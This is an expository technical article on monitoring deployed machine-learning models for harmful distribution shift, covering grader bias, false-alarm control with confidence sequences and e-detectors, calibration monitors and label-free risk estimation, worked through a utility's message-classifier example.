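# Monitoring machine learning performance over long deployments under distribution shift and measurement error

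## What a performance monitor measures, and the errors in it

Performance monitoring is the repeated measurement of how well a machine learning model works after deployment. Before release, developers score the model on a test set, a collection of cases with known correct answers, kept out of the training data. That score describes the model on those cases at that time. The model may then stay in use for months or years, while its users, the events they deal with and the rules for a correct answer change. The measurement process also changes as reviewers come and go, managers rewrite guidelines and sensors age. When the measured error rate rises, an operator therefore has to find out how much of the rise comes from worse model performance and how much from changes in the measurement.

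Suppose an electricity supplier sorts customers' messages with a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Urgent messages go straight to an engineer and routine ones wait in a queue. Every week a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen messages from that week, decides which class each one belonged in, and counts the classifier's mistakes. A dashboard plots the share of the sample that the classifier got wrong each week. The grader is the person, rule or second model that decides whether an output was correct, in this case the reviewer.

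### Risk, baseline and tolerance

A loss is a number that measures how bad a decision was. For the supplier, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. The risk is the model's expected loss on the data it meets at a given time. In this example, it is the probability that the classifier gets a randomly chosen message of that week wrong. The reviewer can't observe the risk directly, so she estimates it by the share of mistakes among 200 messages. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) allows any loss that has fixed limits. Without limits or further assumptions about the data, no sample would show how far the observed average is from the true one, because a rare case could have an arbitrarily large loss.

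The baseline is the performance measured before deployment. If the supplier's developers counted 80 mistakes in 1,000 test messages, the baseline is an 8% error rate. The tolerance is the increase over the baseline that the operator accepts before an alarm is justified, say 2 percentage points. Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider a relative tolerance, such as an error rate a quarter higher than the baseline, and a fixed floor, such as 80% accuracy.

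Many operators have not settled on a performance baseline or a threshold for triggering a review. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops on monitoring that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in 2025. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and called for agreed thresholds.

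A single week's risk may jump for reasons that soon pass, so theorists often work with the running risk, the average of the risk over all time steps since monitoring began:

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ) / t

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, follow Podkopaev and Ramdas in calling for an alarm once the running risk exceeds the baseline risk by more than the tolerance. If the classifier's risk jumps from 8% to 14% after 10 weeks of service, the running risk passes 10% in the sixth week after the jump. If the same jump comes after 50 weeks, the running risk doesn't pass 10% until the 26th week after it, because the average includes more weeks at 8%. This rule delays the alarm even if the risk is known exactly.

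### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs after the baseline was measured. The change can be in which inputs arrive, in which answers are right for them, or both. Three special types of shift have their own names.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. For example, the supplier launches a phone app, and messages become short and full of abbreviations. A report of a sparking meter is still just as urgent, but a classifier trained on long emails may misclassify it.

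In label shift, the classes become more or less common while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of urgent messages wrong and 5% of routine ones. If one message in five is urgent, the classifier's risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. If a stormy month doubles the share of urgent messages to two in five, the risk becomes 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. The risk has risen by more than the tolerance, even though the error rate on each kind of message is unchanged.

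Concept shift is a change in which outputs are correct for given inputs. For example, suppose a regulator rules that any question about a planned power cut is urgent if the household depends on medical equipment. The messages look the same as last month, so the classifier still sends them to the same queue, which is now the wrong one. No statistic computed from the messages alone would reveal the error.

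A shift can also be harmless. If the classifier erred on 8% of urgent and 8% of routine messages, its risk would stay at 8% during the storm. Podkopaev and Ramdas construct a similar case with two clouds of points, one for each class, whose centres lie four standard deviations apart. A dividing line midway between the clouds misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its error rate stays the same when the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. In their example of harmless covariate shift, the points are at first spread evenly over a square and later concentrate towards one corner. A model that has learned the boundary between the classes still classifies them well.

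Real shifts seldom belong to only one category. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that in medicine, an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They conclude that an alarm should depend on the harm a shift does, not on its type. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the observation that some shifts degrade performance and others do not. A harmful shift is therefore one that raises the risk by more than the tolerance.

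### Four parts of a reported change

Suppose the reviewer finds 23 mistakes in one week's 200 messages. The dashboard shows 11.5%, which is 3.5 points above the baseline. Write R₀ for the true risk when the developers measured the baseline and Rₜ for the true risk in week t. Write b for the grader's bias: the error rate the grader would find in an unlimited number of messages, minus the true risk. Write s for sampling noise, the accident of which messages landed in the sample. The baseline figure is then R₀ + b₀ + s₀ and the weekly figure is Rₜ + bₜ + sₜ. Subtracting one from the other gives

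reported change = (Rₜ − R₀) + (bₜ − b₀) + sₜ − s₀

The operator wants to know Rₜ − R₀, the true change in risk. The other terms are the change in the grader's bias, the current sampling noise, and the error in the baseline. The baseline error is subtracted, so a baseline that came out too low by chance makes every later week look worse. The table shows four histories in percentage points.

| What happened | True change in risk | Change in grader's bias | Sampling noise now | Effect of baseline error | Reported change |
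|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A storm makes urgent messages more common | +3.0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +3.5 |
| A stricter reviewer takes over | 0 | +3.0 | +0.5 | 0 | +3.5 |
| An unlucky week follows a lucky baseline | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
| A storm coincides with a more lenient reviewer | +3.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The dashboard plots one number a week, and infinitely many combinations of the four terms could produce that number. The top three rows therefore look the same on the dashboard, and in the bottom row its line stays flat during a harmful shift.

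Averaging over many weeks reduces the sampling noise but not the baseline error, because every weekly comparison uses the same baseline figure. At an error rate of 8%, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points with 200 messages, nearly the whole tolerance. The baseline error has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points with 1,000 test messages. For a guaranteed limit on the baseline error, Zhang and colleagues give a standard margin from Hoeffding's inequality, the square root of ln(1/δ)/(2n) for n test cases. The true baseline risk exceeds the measured baseline plus this margin with probability at most δ. For 1,000 cases and δ = 2.5%, the margin is 4.3 points, more than twice the supplier's tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this bound can be loose when individual losses vary little, and they recommend newer bounds that adapt to the variance.

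The grader's bias needs a separate check, such as having the current reviewer grade old messages again. A constant bias cancels in the subtraction, so a reviewer who has always been too strict has little effect on the comparison. But the average bias can change even if the reviewer doesn't. A reviewer who is lenient with short messages becomes more lenient on average when the phone app makes messages shorter.

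Zhang and colleagues' monitor corrects for one form of grader bias. An auxiliary model labels many cases, and the monitor estimates the resulting error from a small set of true labels and subtracts it. The guarantee assumes that the small set is correct, so any bias in the people who labeled it remains in the estimate.

A change in the grader can also look exactly like concept shift, because in both cases a decision that used to count as correct for a given message now counts as a mistake. If the regulator changed the rule, the risk has risen, whereas a new reviewer who reads the old rule differently changes only the measured risk. Telling the two apart requires a standard of correctness fixed independently of the reviewer, such as a written rule with worked examples.

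Operators seldom record how uncertain their figures are. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops called recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Independence and stationarity

All of these calculations rely on assumptions about how cases arrive. Observations are independent if the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. They are stationary if the distribution producing them does not change over time. Repeated throws of one die have both properties. If someone swaps the die for a loaded one halfway through, the throws are still independent but no longer stationary. Daily rain in a climate without seasons is stationary, since the general pattern stays the same from year to year. It is not independent, because a wet day makes another wet day more likely.

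A test-set score relies on independence for its margin of error and on stationarity for its use as a forecast. The standard deviation of 0.9 points assumes that 1,000 test messages are 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. If a single power cut had produced 60 nearly identical messages, the classifier would probably have got them all right or all wrong, and the 60 would have carried little more information than one. The 8% is informative about next year only if next year's messages come from the same distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas combine the two conditions in one assumption, that new cases are independent draws from the distribution that produced the training data.

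Their monitor then lets the distribution differ in any way from one case to the next, as long as the cases remain independent. Zhang and colleagues likewise let each time step have its own distribution, but require independent draws within a step. Such a monitor can handle the storm's change in the mix of messages, but not the 60 near-copies, because they aren't independent.

### Three budgets

A monitoring budget is a written plan with three parts, and the word "budget" means something different in each.

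An error budget, as used in instrument design, lists the sources of error in a measurement, their sizes and the rule for combining them. The supplier's budget would have a line each for the grader, the weekly sample and the baseline. Combining these errors is a separate problem, because random errors partly cancel and systematic ones may not.

In software operations, "error budget" also means an allowed amount of failure. A service that promises 99.9% availability has an error budget of 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, which its engineers may use for risky updates. The closest counterpart in model monitoring is the tolerance, which limits how much worse the model may get. An instrument designer's error budget instead describes how wrong the measurement of that change may be. A team that confuses the two could see a 2-point tolerance and believe it had accounted for 2 points of measurement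 error.

The false-alarm budget is the probability or rate of false alarms allowed over the whole monitoring period. It covers the whole period because a check repeated every week has many chances to raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas set one limit on the probability that the monitor will ever raise a false alarm. They typically assign half of it to uncertainty in the baseline and half to uncertainty in deployment, so a 5% budget allows 2.5% for each.

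The label budget is the number or share of cases for which the operator may obtain a trusted label. The supplier labels 200 messages a week, or 10,400 a year. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) applies the term to a deployed model that its operators may want to modify. The same budget covers labels for choosing a change and for judging whether it helps, and labels requested for audits count against it.

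Tightening one budget means loosening another. A smaller false-alarm budget requires stronger evidence, which takes more labels or a longer wait. An unexplained grader bias can use up the tolerance no matter how many labels the operator buys.

### What practitioners monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest picture of current practice. This multivocal review analysed 136 studies, 100 from academic publications and 36 from gray literature (websites, white papers and tool documentation), and excluded large language models. Because it counts publications, it shows what people write about more reliably than what companies run.

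Monitors most commonly track model performance, changes in the input data and anomalous inputs. Covariate shift, which much of the industry calls "data drift", has a larger share in the gray literature (26%) than in the formal literature (18%). To detect it, most monitors compare the distribution of recent inputs with an earlier one, using statistical tests or distance measures. Where labels exist, monitors track scores such as accuracy, precision and recall. Only one study monitored business value or user engagement.

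Nearly half of the studies need no correct answers. They track the inputs, the model's stated confidence or its disagreement with a second model, so they do not measure the risk directly. Other studies rely on experts to label cases and, as Naveed and colleagues observe, assume that those labels are always correct, which amounts to setting the grader's bias to zero.

A year later, largely the same team published *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review restricted to systems in production and extended to generative AI. They found that operational performance (speed, cost, failures), changes in inputs, safety and changes in the model's predictions received the most attention in the 94 sources. They warn that a change in predictions, which an operator can see without labels, is a proxy and does not establish that performance has fallen.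 Only two sources monitored concept shift, which was among the most common aspects of model behaviour in the 2025 review. The two reviews drew on different literature and sorted it differently, so the contrast does not show that practice changed in a year.

Both reviews contain little evidence that the monitors work. About 13% of the studies in the 2025 review included an evaluation in an industrial setting. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine tested the monitor in live production.

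## Testing for a rise in error without accumulating false alarms

False alarms accumulate quickly when an operator repeats an ordinary statistical test. Suppose the electricity supplier grades a fresh sample each day and uses a test at the 1% level, which wrongly signals a rise 1% of the time. The daily samples are independent, so if the classifier never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. At the 5% level, the supplier would reach that chance in 69 days.

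Pooling all the data collected so far means that successive tests share data, which slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 sequences of 1,000 cases with a true average of 0.6 and computed an ordinary 90% lower bound for the average. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time, as expected. When they checked it continuously as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

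The textbook remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm probability among the tests. A 5% limit over 52 weekly checks leaves about 0.1% for each check. With 200 messages a week and a baseline of exactly 8%, the supplier would raise an alarm at an observed error rate of about 14%, instead of 11.2% without the correction. If the true error rate jumped to 14%, the chance of detecting it in a single weekly check would be about 51%, down from 88%.

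Monitoring without an end date requires dividing the false alarm budget into infinitely many shares, one for each check. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the share at each check, but the margin of error stopped shrinking because the increasingly strict levels cancelled the benefit of more data. Shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th check let the margin shrink, but the bound was looser than one built for continuous checking.

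### False alarms in common drift detectors

Drift detectors, which compare recent inputs with a reference sample, face the same problem. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted the false alarms of five detectors on a census dataset with 14 features and about 30,000 records. The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share between the two samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD) compare all features together, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records.

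Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with daily batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each run with five random seeds. The batches came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. In a separate experiment with batches of 200, Singh raised people's recorded ages by 5 to 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Drift days flagged, 5-year shift | 20-year shift |
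|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

PSI raised an alarm every day on batches of 50. Singh used ten bins and the customary threshold of 0.2. With 50 records, sampling noise alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 per feature, so at least one of 14 features will nearly always exceed the threshold. MMD did not have this problem, but it missed every drift.

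According to Singh's abstract, a Bonferroni correction across the features reduced false alarms but often caused the tests to miss drift. The detailed results don't support this. Singh reports identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction at every batch size, and gives no detection rates for the corrected tests. Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Even the uncorrected counts look too low. One test a day at the 5% level should produce 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, but the three statistical tests averaged between 0.0 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.007 would produce about 0.2, so both sets of results may come from the stricter threshold. The study is good evidence against PSI on small batches, but it doesn't measure how much drift the tests miss because of a Bonferroni correction.

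### Confidence sequences and e-processes

An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers the true value with 95% probability at one sample size, which the analyst must fix in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all cover the true value, so an operator can check it after every case and stop at any time.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that the classifier's error rate is at most 10%, the supplier's baseline plus its tolerance. She starts with £1. Each mistake the classifier makes multiplies her wealth by 1.36, and each correct decision multiplies it by 0.96. If the error rate is exactly 10%, each message multiplies her wealth on average by 0.1 × 1.36 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 1, so she can't expect to profit. If the error rate is lower, she can expect to lose money.

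GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a software library that tracks the performance of AI systems, derives the guarantee from Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of at most 1, its chance of reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Ville's inequality extends this from one moment to the whole future. For a wealth process W that starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't be expected to grow,

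P(Wₜ ≥ 1/δ at any time t) ≤ δ

The gambler therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20 while the error rate stays at or below 10%. If the error rate rises to 14%, her wealth grows by about 0.8% per message in the long run and typically reaches £20 after about 380 messages, or about two weeks of the supplier's labels. The 5% limit holds whatever the size of her bet, but a much larger bet can keep her from detecting the rise. With factors of 2.8 and 0.8, for example, she would usually lose nearly all her money even at 14%.

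The gambler's wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be inspected at any time without raising the false-alarm probability above its limit, δ. An e-process is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the claim being tested is true. To get a confidence sequence, the analyst runs a separate bet against each possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ.

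### A monitor for the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply this idea to harmful shift. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U on the baseline risk from the labeled test set. The bound may fail with probability δ_S, where S stands for "source", the original data.
2. After each new labeled case or batch, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk. The probability that Lₜ is ever too high is at most δ_T, where T stands for "target", the data in deployment.
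3. Raise an alarm as soon as Lₜ > U + ε, where ε is the tolerance.

To bound the probability of a false alarm, suppose the running risk never exceeds the baseline risk by more than ε. If U is at or above the true baseline risk and Lₜ is at or below the true running risk, then Lₜ can't exceed U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the two bounds to fail, which happens with probability at most δ = δ_S + δ_T.

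For the lower bound they use a result that Howard and colleagues published in 2021, the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound. Write Zᵢ for the loss on case i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and Ẑᵢ for the average of the earlier losses. Then

Vₜ = (Z₁ − Ẑ₁)² + … + (Zₜ − Ẑₜ)²

Lₜ = (Z₁ + … + Zₜ)/t − u(Vₜ)/t

The function u sets how far the total observed loss may run above its expected value by chance. In the simple version on GLIDE's page, u(v) is the number that solves

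∫₀¹ exp(βu − ψ(β)v) dβ = 1/δ_T, with ψ(β) = −ln(1 − β) − β

The exponential is the wealth of a gambler whose bet size is set by β, and the integral averages over all values of β because the best one is unknown in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead weight the bets by a gamma distribution and solve the equation numerically. The variance term Vₜ tightens the bound when mistakes are rare.

The guarantee requires correct labels, in addition to the fixed limits on losses and the independence already mentioned. A bound based directly on betting is tighter, but it assumes that every case has the same expected loss, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use it only for the baseline and for deployment data with a constant risk. According to GLIDE, the same kind of bound works for the monitor of Zhang and colleagues, which relies mostly on automatic labels.

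Uncertainty in the baseline can cause most of the delay before an alarm. Suppose the supplier's error rate is 14% from the first day of service and δ_T is 2.5%. If the baseline were known to be exactly 8%, the alarm line would be at 10%, and GLIDE's version of the bound would cross it after about 1,000 messages, or five weeks. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, a test set of 1,000 cases added a margin of about 2.5 points to the baseline. The same margin would raise the supplier's alarm line to 12.5% and the wait to about 7,300 messages, or 36 weeks. Ten times as many test messages would cut the margin to about 0.8 points and the wait to about eight weeks.

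Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the procedure on simulated and real data. In one simulation, the frequencies of two overlapping classes changed, and the monitor had to detect a rise of more than 5 percentage points in the error rate within 2,000 cases. Over 250 repetitions at each of 20 class frequencies, monitors using bounds that adapt to the variance detected more of the harmful shifts than one using a Hoeffding bound, and needed fewer cases. In another simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 percentage points every 200 cases. Only the conjugate-mixture bound is valid under such drift, and the monitor using it consistently raised an alarm.

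With real images, the rise in error didn't match the visible damage. A small neural network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, scrawled over or displaced, with an alarm that tolerated a rise in error of up to 10 points. Only displacement consistently set off the alarm across five separately trained networks, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. A second model outputs a set of possible labels for each photograph. The rate at which this set missed the true label consistently rose by more than 5 points only under the heaviest of three levels of fog.

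Podkopaev and Ramdas also ran conformal test martingales, e-processes that grow as evidence accumulates against the hypothesis that the data are independent draws from one distribution. The martingales behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one. They didn't grow at all when the data had shifted before monitoring began, because the shifted data all came from a single distribution.

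### The inertia of a running average

In all these tests of the risk monitor, the shift was present from the start or began within a few hundred cases. A model in long service has a much longer clean history, which lengthens the delay built into the running risk. Suppose its risk stays at the baseline for 1,000 rounds and then jumps by 10 percentage points. After k more rounds, the running risk has risen by 10k/(1,000 + k) points. It takes another 1,000 rounds to rise by 5 points. In general, after T clean rounds, a jump of Δ lifts the running risk by the tolerance ε only after

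k = Tε/(Δ − ε) rounds

The delay is proportional to the length of the clean history. A temporary failure that ends before round k never triggers an alarm. GLIDE's page gives the same warning about isolated spikes and recommends averaging only the most recent batches to restore sensitivity.

### Restarts and the average time to a false alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a new copy of the test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any copy does. A copy that started just before the change has almost no data from before the change to outweigh. But each copy can raise a false alarm, so the overall chance of one is no longer limited to δ. Instead, a theorem that Lorden published in 1971 shows that the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed, is at least 1/δ.

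The same δ gives much weaker protection against false alarms in the restarted monitor. With δ = 5%, the original monitor has at most one chance in 20 of ever raising a false alarm, whereas the restarted one may raise its first after 20 steps on average. Shekhar and Ramdas suggest a δ of 0.001 as a rough guide for monitors of this kind in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023).

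*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), a review, distinguishes limits on the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm, on the probability of a false alarm by a set date, and on the probability of ever raising one. Independent daily tests at the 1% level have an ARL of 100 days and are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. If the tests depend on one another, the ARL can be shorter, but *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that it is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2 for tests at level α, which is 50.5 days at 1%.

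A monitor with a long average run length (ARL) can still raise false alarms early. For example, a monitor that raises its first false alarm on day 1 half the time and on day 2,000 the other half has an ARL of about 1,000 days. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore supplements the ARL with limits on the probability of a false alarm by fixed times.

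### E-detectors and backward confidence sequences

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned restarts into a general method that needs neither independent nor identically distributed data. Suppose a new gambler joins with £1 before every message, and all of them place the same bet. Write Fₙ for the factor that message n applies to their wealth, 1.36 after a mistake and 0.96 after a correct decision. Their total wealth follows the Shiryaev–Roberts rule:

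Mₙ = Fₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1)

The CUSUM rule, short for "cumulative sum", tracks only the richest gambler:

Mₙ = Fₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

While the error rate is at most 10%, no gambler can expect a profit, so the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of gamblers who have joined. An e-detector is any non-negative process M with this property, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ. If the supplier raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold A, then M_τ is at least A at the alarm, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least A. Saha and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that the chance of a false alarm within the first m steps is also at most m/A, so very early false alarms are unlikely when A is large.

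With a CUSUM threshold of 10,400, the number of messages the supplier labels in a year, the first false alarm comes after a year or more on average. A jump in the error rate from 8% to 14% triggers an alarm after about six weeks. Multiplying the threshold by 20 limits the chance of a false alarm in the first year to 5% and adds only about two weeks to the delay, because wealth grows exponentially once the error rate has risen. The length of the clean history doesn't affect the delay, because the max in the CUSUM rule keeps restarting the bet at £1.

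The e-detector responds to the current risk, not the running risk. If a storm pushes the error rate above 10% for two months, an alarm is correct by this standard, even if the average error rate since deployment is still within tolerance.

Shin and colleagues tested an e-detector on the points margin in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a US basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average margin of −1 or worse as normal, watched for an average above +1, and assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

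An e-detector of this kind needs a known dividing line between normal and changed performance, but Shekhar and Ramdas's detectors do not. Their simpler detector raises an alarm when the current interval of a confidence sequence no longer overlaps an earlier one. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, but its detection delay grows roughly as the square root of T, the length of the clean history before the change. The delay grows more slowly than for the running risk because the detector has no tolerance, so any detectable movement of the average is enough to trigger an alarm.

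Shekhar and Ramdas's main detector adds a backward confidence sequence, which starts from the newest observation and works back in time. It raises an alarm when the forward and backward sequences no longer overlap. The ARL is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, and their upper bound on the expected delay does not grow with T. In one simulated run with noise of standard deviation 1, the mean shifted from 0 to 0.4 at step 800, and the detector raised an alarm at step 1,264. Their version for harmful shift compares an upper bound on past risk with a lower bound on recent risk. Halving the rise in risk roughly quadruples the delay. The computation grows over time because the detector rebuilds the backward sequence at every step.

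### What a lifetime guarantee costs

A monitor can use restarts and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm if it gives less weight to processes that start later. Saha and Ramdas give the process that starts at step s a weight πₛ, with weights that add up to at most 1. The weighted sum is then an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies again. A process that starts late must grow more to make up for its small weight, which adds a detection delay proportional to the logarithm of T.

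Saha and Ramdas study the case in which nobody knows beforehand which distribution is the normal one. In this case, a monitor with a limited lifetime chance of false alarms has some chance of never detecting a change, so its average detection delay is infinite. They instead state a delay within which the monitor is very likely to detect the change.

The table gives approximate delays for the supplier when the error rate jumps from 8% to 14%. It assumes a baseline of exactly 8% and the bet described above, which suits a jump of this size. The weights in the second row are πₛ = 1/(s(s + 1)).

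| Monitor | Limit on false alarms | Delay after 1 clean year | Delay after 10 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running risk, with no sampling noise | No false alarms | 26 weeks | 260 weeks |
| Weighted restarts | At most 5% chance ever | 14 weeks | 16 weeks |
| CUSUM e-detector, threshold 208,000 | At most 5% chance in the first year | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM e-detector, threshold 10,400 | First false alarm after a year or more on average | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |

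For this jump, a lifetime guarantee with restarts costs a few weeks, while a guarantee about the running risk costs years.

### Monitoring calibration

A model that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Calibration can deteriorate while accuracy stays the same. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which is designed to detect changes in calibration. PIT stands for probability integral transform, the probability the model gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If a model gives a 90% chance of at most 50 urgent messages tomorrow and exactly 50 arrive, the PIT is 0.9.

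PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The monitor keeps a histogram of past ranks and bets that new ones will fall where earlier ones were concentrated, so the bet tends to gain only if the ranks are uneven. It starts a new bet at each step s, weighted by 1/(s(s + 1)), and raises an alarm when the weighted total of all the bets reaches 1/α. The false-alarm limit requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations would not change their joint distribution. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that successive forecast errors can break this condition.

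Farran ran PITMonitor with a 5% limit on false alarms on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 stable cases followed by 2,500 drifting ones. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in all the others. Detection took an average of 77 cases after an abrupt change, 189 after a gradual one and 1,919 after a change that began in one region of the inputs and spread.

ADWIN, an older detector that adapts the length of its window, had a lower false alarm rate than PITMonitor, at 0.9%, and shorter delays, at 27, 27 and 115 cases. Four other detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams, though Farran left them at their default settings. ADWIN limits false alarms only within a single window, so its rate could grow on a longer stream, whereas PITMonitor's cannot exceed 5% on a stream of any length if its assumption holds. These results give an operator who replaces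 the model every few thousand cases no reason to prefer PITMonitor.

After a long stable period, PITMonitor's histogram adapts slowly to a new pattern. Cases that follow the new pattern also join the sample that later cases are ranked against, so the pattern gradually looks normal and the evidence of a change fades. Farran's test had only 2,500 stable cases, so it provides little evidence about a change that comes after 100,000. PITMonitor also raises an alarm when calibration improves, and if normal conditions vary with the season, the threshold would have to adapt to them.

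In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) prevent the fading by comparing every new case with the same n reference cases. The ranks then depend on one another, because any peculiarity of the reference sample affects them all. Kuang and Xia derive the exact chance that case t takes rank j if nothing has changed, which is (1 + Nⱼ)/(n + t), where Nⱼ counts the earlier cases with that rank. Betting at these odds keeps the lifetime limit on false alarms. They also prove that any fixed n limits how powerfully any procedure that works for every distribution can detect a shift, so a small reference sample restricts detection however long the monitoring lasts.

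### Windows and moving targets

A confidence sequence is valid only for the quantity it was built to cover, which can come to differ from the one the operator wants to track. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows the effect of this mismatch using DISCERN, a method for checking whether an updated model is worse than the one it replaces. DISCERN tracks the difference in risk between the two models with a confidence sequence at a nominal error level of 5%. Across 4,290 streams where this difference was constant, the sequence missed the true value at some point in only one.

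Balachandran then made the difference vary over time and checked whether the sequence covered its running average, using 715 streams for each kind of drift. The sequence missed that average at some point in 6.4% of streams under smooth drift, slightly above the nominal 5%, and in 15.9% under sudden bursts, about three times the nominal rate. Neither result contradicts the theory, because this type of sequence covers a weighted average that gives early cases more weight and lags behind the plain average when the risk changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas chose the conjugate-mixture bound for drifting data because it covers the plain average.

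To address this, Balachandran restarted the sequence every 2,000 cases and compared it with the average for that window alone. On 429 streams of each kind, the restarted sequence missed its target in 0.01% of windows under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts. Without restarts, the sequence missed its target in 6.3% of the streams with smooth drift and 15.6% of those with bursts.

These figures measure different things, because each stream contained 20 windows. Under smooth drift, about one of the 8,580 windows failed, so the restarts clearly helped. Under bursts, 6.5% of the windows failed, or about 560, which is more than one per stream on average. Balachandran attributes the excess over 5% to bursts shorter than the window. But even if every window meets its 5% limit, each restart adds another chance of failure. If each window had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the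 chance of at least one failure in 20 windows would be 64%. An operator who wants to keep that chance to 5% over the whole period therefore has to divide the 5% among the windows.

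## Estimating performance when labels are missing, late or selected

Risk monitors like those of Podkopaev and Ramdas need the true label for every case they count. Many operators get labels late, for only a few cases, or not at all, so they have to estimate the risk from the inputs and the model's outputs.

Such an estimate can't detect a change in which labels are correct if the messages stay the same. Suppose the electricity supplier's reviewer leaves and nobody grades messages for a year. If nothing else changes, the classifier's risk stays at 8%. If a new rule from the regulator makes 12% of all messages urgent, and the classifier had correctly treated those messages as routine, the risk rises to 20%. Customers send the same messages in both cases, so the estimate would be the same.

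An estimate computed from the messages, the classifier's outputs and the old test set must be the same in both versions. An estimate of 8% would be 12 percentage points too low in the second version, and an estimate of 14% would be 6 points off in either. No method can guarantee an estimate less than 6 points off in both, and waiting longer doesn't help, because the two versions keep producing the same data.

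Every label-free method, including those that use optimal transport to map old inputs onto new ones, therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the two versions. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, define deterioration for the general case, in which the rule for correct answers may change after training, but prove their results only for the case where the rule stays the same.

### Estimating the risk from the model's confidence

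The simplest approach uses the classifier's own scores. Suppose it gave 200 of the 1,000 test messages a high score and sent them to an engineer, and 160 of those were urgent. It gave the other 800 a low score, and 40 of those were urgent. A message with a high score therefore has an 80% chance of being urgent, and one with a low score has a 5% chance. A real classifier produces many scores, so the analyst fits a calibrator, a function that converts each score into a probability.

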